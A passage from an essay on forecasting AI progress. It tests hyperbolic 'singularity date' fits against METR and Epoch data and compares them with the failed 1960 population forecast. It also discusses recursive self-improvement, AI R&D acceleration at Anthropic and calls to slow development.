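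On Epoch's figures, progress sped up once and then held roughly steady. A straight line on the index doesn't mean that everything about AI grows linearly, because the index's points have no natural unit. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose from 125.8 to 150 and the time horizon from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or about four points for each doubling of the horizon. If that ratio holds more generally, 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about six months, and 15 points a year to just over three months. These are close to METR's 196 and 89 days, so the two measures seem to reflect the same speed-up.

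The same exchange rate lets us check a hyperbola against the index. The curve that reaches infinity at the start of 2028 requires the yearly gain to rise from about 12 points in September 2024 to 31 in September 2026, and nothing like that happened. *AI 2027*'s slower curve, with its date of December 2028, is much harder to rule out. It requires a rise from about 10 to 18 points, with an average of 12 over the two years. Picking a few well-known models even gives it some support, because the best score rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, 12 from o1 to GPT-5 and 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. But a single strong or weak release can change these rates considerably, and Epoch's trend uses many more models.

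A single change of pace describes the index better so far. It also has a plausible cause. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's suggestion that companies had begun training models more heavily to carry out long tasks on their own, which METR noted could be a one-time boost. Another year at 14 to 16 points would be strong evidence against the December 2028 curve, which requires an average of more than 20 over that year.

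### Explicit hyperbolas

Some forecasters have fitted the hyperbola itself and read off the date. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a contributor to an online forum did this with METR's horizons. The date depended on the exponent he assumed:

| Exponent | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

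The first three dates have passed. METR's best time-horizon estimate in November 2025 was a little over five hours, so the simple hyperbola failed within three months of publication. The third date was two days after the date forecast in 1960, a coincidence the contributor found funny.

He had reported that the hyperbolas fitted better than an exponential, but his comparison was flawed. He fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then judged all of them by their errors in the original units. This put the exponential at a disadvantage at long horizons, where the errors are largest. Another contributor fitted both the same way and found that the exponential had about half the squared error of the hyperbola with exponent 2. The exponential also fitted better when both were fitted to logarithms. The first contributor accepted the correction. An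 S-shaped curve and a curve that accelerates without ever reaching infinity fitted about as well as the exponential, so the result did not prove steady growth either.

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is openly comic, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it shows clearly how a fit can produce a date from very little. It uses five series: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of preprints about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series Pedersen fitted

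y = k/(t0 − t) + c

where k and c differ between series and t0 is the singularity date. Here k only sets the scale, and the exponent is 1.

Fitting all five series together gave no date. The fit kept improving as t0 moved later, because a hyperbola with a very distant t0 is nearly a straight line, and straight lines described most of the series well. When that happens, a computer search returns the latest date it is allowed to try. Pedersen therefore tested each series separately, looking for a finite date that fitted better than those on either side. Only the count of preprints had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034.

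The method is more careful than the joke suggests, because it allows for a series having no singularity. But choosing the one series in five that produces a date makes a chance result more likely. That series counts papers about emergence, so it can't grow past the total number of papers. Pedersen himself says it measures how often researchers write about a fashionable subject. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change, because MMLU had no influence on it.

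Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention accelerates. The claim about machines doesn't follow, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and so have to flatten as models improve. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means the amount is growing exponentially.

The singularity date is also a poor guide to how fast something is growing. On a simple hyperbola with eight years left, the part of the count above the constant c grows by only about 12.5% a year. METR's time horizon, doubling every 89 days, grows about seventeen-fold a year, yet this is exponential growth, which has no singularity date.

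*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* proposes human population growth since the Industrial Revolution as a model for AI. Because population stopped following its accelerating curve, the three researchers conclude that general constraints will keep AI from a singularity too. The analogy is a reasonable warning against extending a curve to infinity, but it doesn't indicate when AI would leave its curve or what the equivalent of the demographic transition would be.

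The most recent paper with a striking date turns out not to forecast it. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, apply the equation behind the halving of world population by 2064 to humanoid robots. They start with about 10,000 robots in 2025 and assume a billion in 2050, a figure from the bank Morgan Stanley. For the years between, they borrow the timing of the bank's scenario for the United States. Their curve for the number of robots is

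da/dt = (q + ra)e^(Ka^γ)

where a is the number of robots in billions. The constant q covers production that doesn't depend on how many robots exist, r covers production that grows with their number, and K and γ determine how growth speeds up or slows down as the total rises. A positive K would give a singularity date, but the fitted K is −1.9, so growth slows instead. If the curve continues, there are about 4 billion robots in 2100 and 10.2 billion people, and robots never catch up within the century.

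The number of robots equals the number of people in 2050 only in a test that Zaccone and colleagues call "deliberately extreme". They assume that robots begin helping to build other robots in 2035, then solve for the production rate that makes the two numbers equal in 2050, so the date is an input. Without a separate channel for robot-built robots, the number of robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years to match the number of people by then. Milder versions, in which robots start building robots in 2050, give dates between about 2083 and 2100.

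The curve fits its twelve points with a typical error of about 3%, much better than an exponential or a logistic curve. But the points all come from one market scenario, and only the 2025 figure is an estimate of existing robots, so the comparison shows which equation best reproduces a bank's expectations. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this and say the decisive test would be annual counts of robots in use.

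## Which of the old failures could recur in AI forecasts

Hyperbolic population growth depended on a loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. The loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. Forecasts of accelerating AI progress assume a similar loop, in which better models speed up AI research and the faster research improves the models enough to speed up the research again.

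### Whether better models keep speeding up research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this loop must be to sustain itself. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the yearly improvement in algorithms then rises by more than 1%, progress speeds up by itself. If it rises by less, progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers and chips.

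World population passed this test easily until the 1960s. On the 1960 curve, a 1% larger population meant a yearly increase about 2% larger. The population has doubled since the mid-1970s, but the yearly increase is about the same as it was then, so the effect of a 1% larger population on the yearly increase has dropped from about 2% to about zero.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

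| Link in the loop | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, divided by growth in research effort | 1, since both roughly triple each year |
| Extra research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | unknown |
| Index points gained from more efficient algorithms | 6.5 (about 7 points per tripling) |

For the loop to sustain itself, the unknown number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is roughly 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. The loop therefore looked too weak to sustain itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

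The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, while the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also published in September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures above imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. These estimates are too far apart to put much weight on either.

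The blogger Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments, which were that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain would need much more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. Signs of acceleration have since appeared, at least at Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To reach it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August 2026 it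 had not reached the threshold.

That finding held for about three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before that filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

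METR's report is strong evidence that the loop exists, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of the published figures also suggests that much of the gain in productivity doesn't lead to faster model improvement. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Staff probably exaggerated somewhat, and some of the gap is a delay, since the pace of improvement is averaged over a year. The rest of the gain presumably went into less important work or was lost waiting for experiments.

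AI differs from population growth in who decides how the gains are used. Parents used their new wealth for things other than children, but AI companies have every reason to use better models to develop the next ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI was already speeding up the company's work, though fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. If the AI feedback loop weakens, it will more likely be because research gets harder than because companies use the gains for something else. According to Smith's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that research has already become harder, since each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before.

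A closer parallel is the temporary boost that falling death rates gave to population growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" in AI. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that stage ten times as efficient, training would still need 55% of the original computing power, and further improvements to that stage could never bring the total below half. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down until AI could improve the other stage too.

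### Slow steps in the loop

A population can grow only so fast, because people can have only so many children and those children take years to become parents. World population growth slowed long before it reached that limit.

For AI, the corresponding limit is the time between one model and the next model it helps build. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the time never falls below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it has no singularity date.

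This is a good reason to reject the infinity, but it has little bearing on the next few years. On *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes a tenth of the time left until December 2028. If no doubling could take less than a month, the horizon would still follow the curve until February 2028, when it would reach about 5,000 hours at 80% success, or two and a half working years. Jurkovic thought 250 hours would be enough for a superhuman coder. The objection about the length of pregnancy had the same weakness in 1961.

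Training runs do not yet look like much of an obstacle. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Some of these may have been refinements of an existing model, so the time between full generations could be longer than these gaps.

The need to run experiments could slow the loop more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every new idea has to be tested on scarce chips, a company that multiplies its AI researchers without buying more chips will mostly get a longer queue of untested ideas. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wide disagreement among experts about whether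 this would block the loop. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra labour can replace chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. After that, the company needs more computing power before further improvements help. Real algorithms are less restrictive than this, but there is evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones.

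The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a shortage would probably show up first as slower growth in that stock. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis as well. Nobody could shorten the time children take to grow up, but AI companies can reduce their own delays by building more data centres or running smaller experiments.

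### Slowing down on purpose

Von Foerster and his co-authors urged people to halve the birth rate. It did fall by about half, but policy probably caused only a small part of the decline.

Some of the pressure to slow AI development comes from the companies developing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a slower pace so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September, with no fixed end.

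A two-week pause delays a forecast date by about two weeks without changing the shape of the curve. There is little sign so far that calls for a slowdown have slowed Anthropic. It finished training another internal model in September or October, and METR still estimated its October pace at about twice the earlier rate. But October was only a few weeks after Amodei's essay, which is too soon to judge what a lasting agreement might do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised further safety and security measures.

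Fertility fell without enforcement because hundreds of millions of couples wanted smaller families. An agreement among AI companies needs far fewer people to cooperate, but each company gains by breaking it. Local opposition to data centres is more like the fall in fertility, because residents act for their own reasons, without a global agreement. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. About $85 billion worth of projects had been cancelled over three years. If progress depends on computing power, these cancellations could slow AI without anyone intending to change the course of research.

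### Record scores and the rate of gain

World population still matched the 1960 forecast in the early 1990s, long after its growth rate had fallen below the forecast rate. AI forecasts could fail in the same way. A new model usually sets a record whether progress is speeding up, steady or slowing down, so a run of records is weak evidence of acceleration. On Epoch's public index, the yearly gain has been fairly steady since 2024.

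In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders may never see some of the scores that matter for AI, whereas everyone could eventually see population figures, even if they came out a few years late.

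The growth-rate test turns this speed-up into a date. On a hyperbola, the ratio of two growth rates depends only on the date, because the exponent cancels. The dates below come from comparing average progress in the year to October 2026 with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The comparison assumes that each index point stands for the same percentage gain in some underlying ability.

| Speed-up | Implied singularity date |
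|---|---|
| 1.5 times | November 2028 |
| 1.9 times | October 2027 |
| 2.8 times | February 2027 |

The central date is close to Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which continued acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year of November 2026. But the table assumes a hyperbola, and a single jump in pace fits the finding about as well. Rodriguez describes the line through Anthropic's scores as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. After a single jump, the pace would stay where it is. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in October 2027 would require the pace over the six months to April 2027 to average twice that of the past year, so the two should soon be easy to tell apart if Anthropic keeps sharing its scores.

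### Critics who expected an early failure

The 1960 curve predicted population reasonably well for more than three decades, and much better than forecasts that population would soon level off. Some critics had good reasons to think the curve's success could not last, but knowing why growth must eventually slow isn't enough to predict when it will.

People who doubted that AI progress would speed up have had a similar problem. *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve was too low in its first year, and Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem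 in 2026. He expects models to get better at AI research just as suddenly.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the opposite view in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. He may be right about the long run, but so were the demographers who rejected the 1960 curve. The safer forecast in 1960 was that growth would continue at its current rate.

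### If money can buy researchers

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that hyperbolic growth had stopped in about 1960 but could start again. For most of history, extra output supported more people, some of whom had new ideas that raised output further. Industry increasingly turned output into machines. A tractor can replace many farm workers, but it doesn't invent anything, so when population growth stopped accelerating, economic growth did too. AI could restore the feedback by letting money buy researchers directly. If spending on AI systems that do research kept rising with output, growth could accelerate until it met some other bottleneck.

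Alexander called the argument very speculative and credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano. His date is a little early, since world output grew slightly faster between 1960 and 1973 than in the 1950s. Otherwise his explanation fits the record well, and it shows why decades of steady growth don't rule out another acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a more recent version of the argument. If a chip cost $2 an hour to run and did the work of a skilled office worker, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips.

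Tom Reed's *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* contains an objection, though he did not write it as a reply to Alexander. Reed thinks that getting good at solving problems requires a source of them, and that the only source is slow, expensive, step-by-step work in the real world. If he is right, a company could buy a million AI researchers and still have to wait to see how their inventions worked in use. He calls this a suspicion, and it seems weaker for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many answers at once, than for the economy as a whole, which includes building, farming and medicine.

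Alexander's loop also needs AI to raise output enough to pay for its own expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, and most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors.
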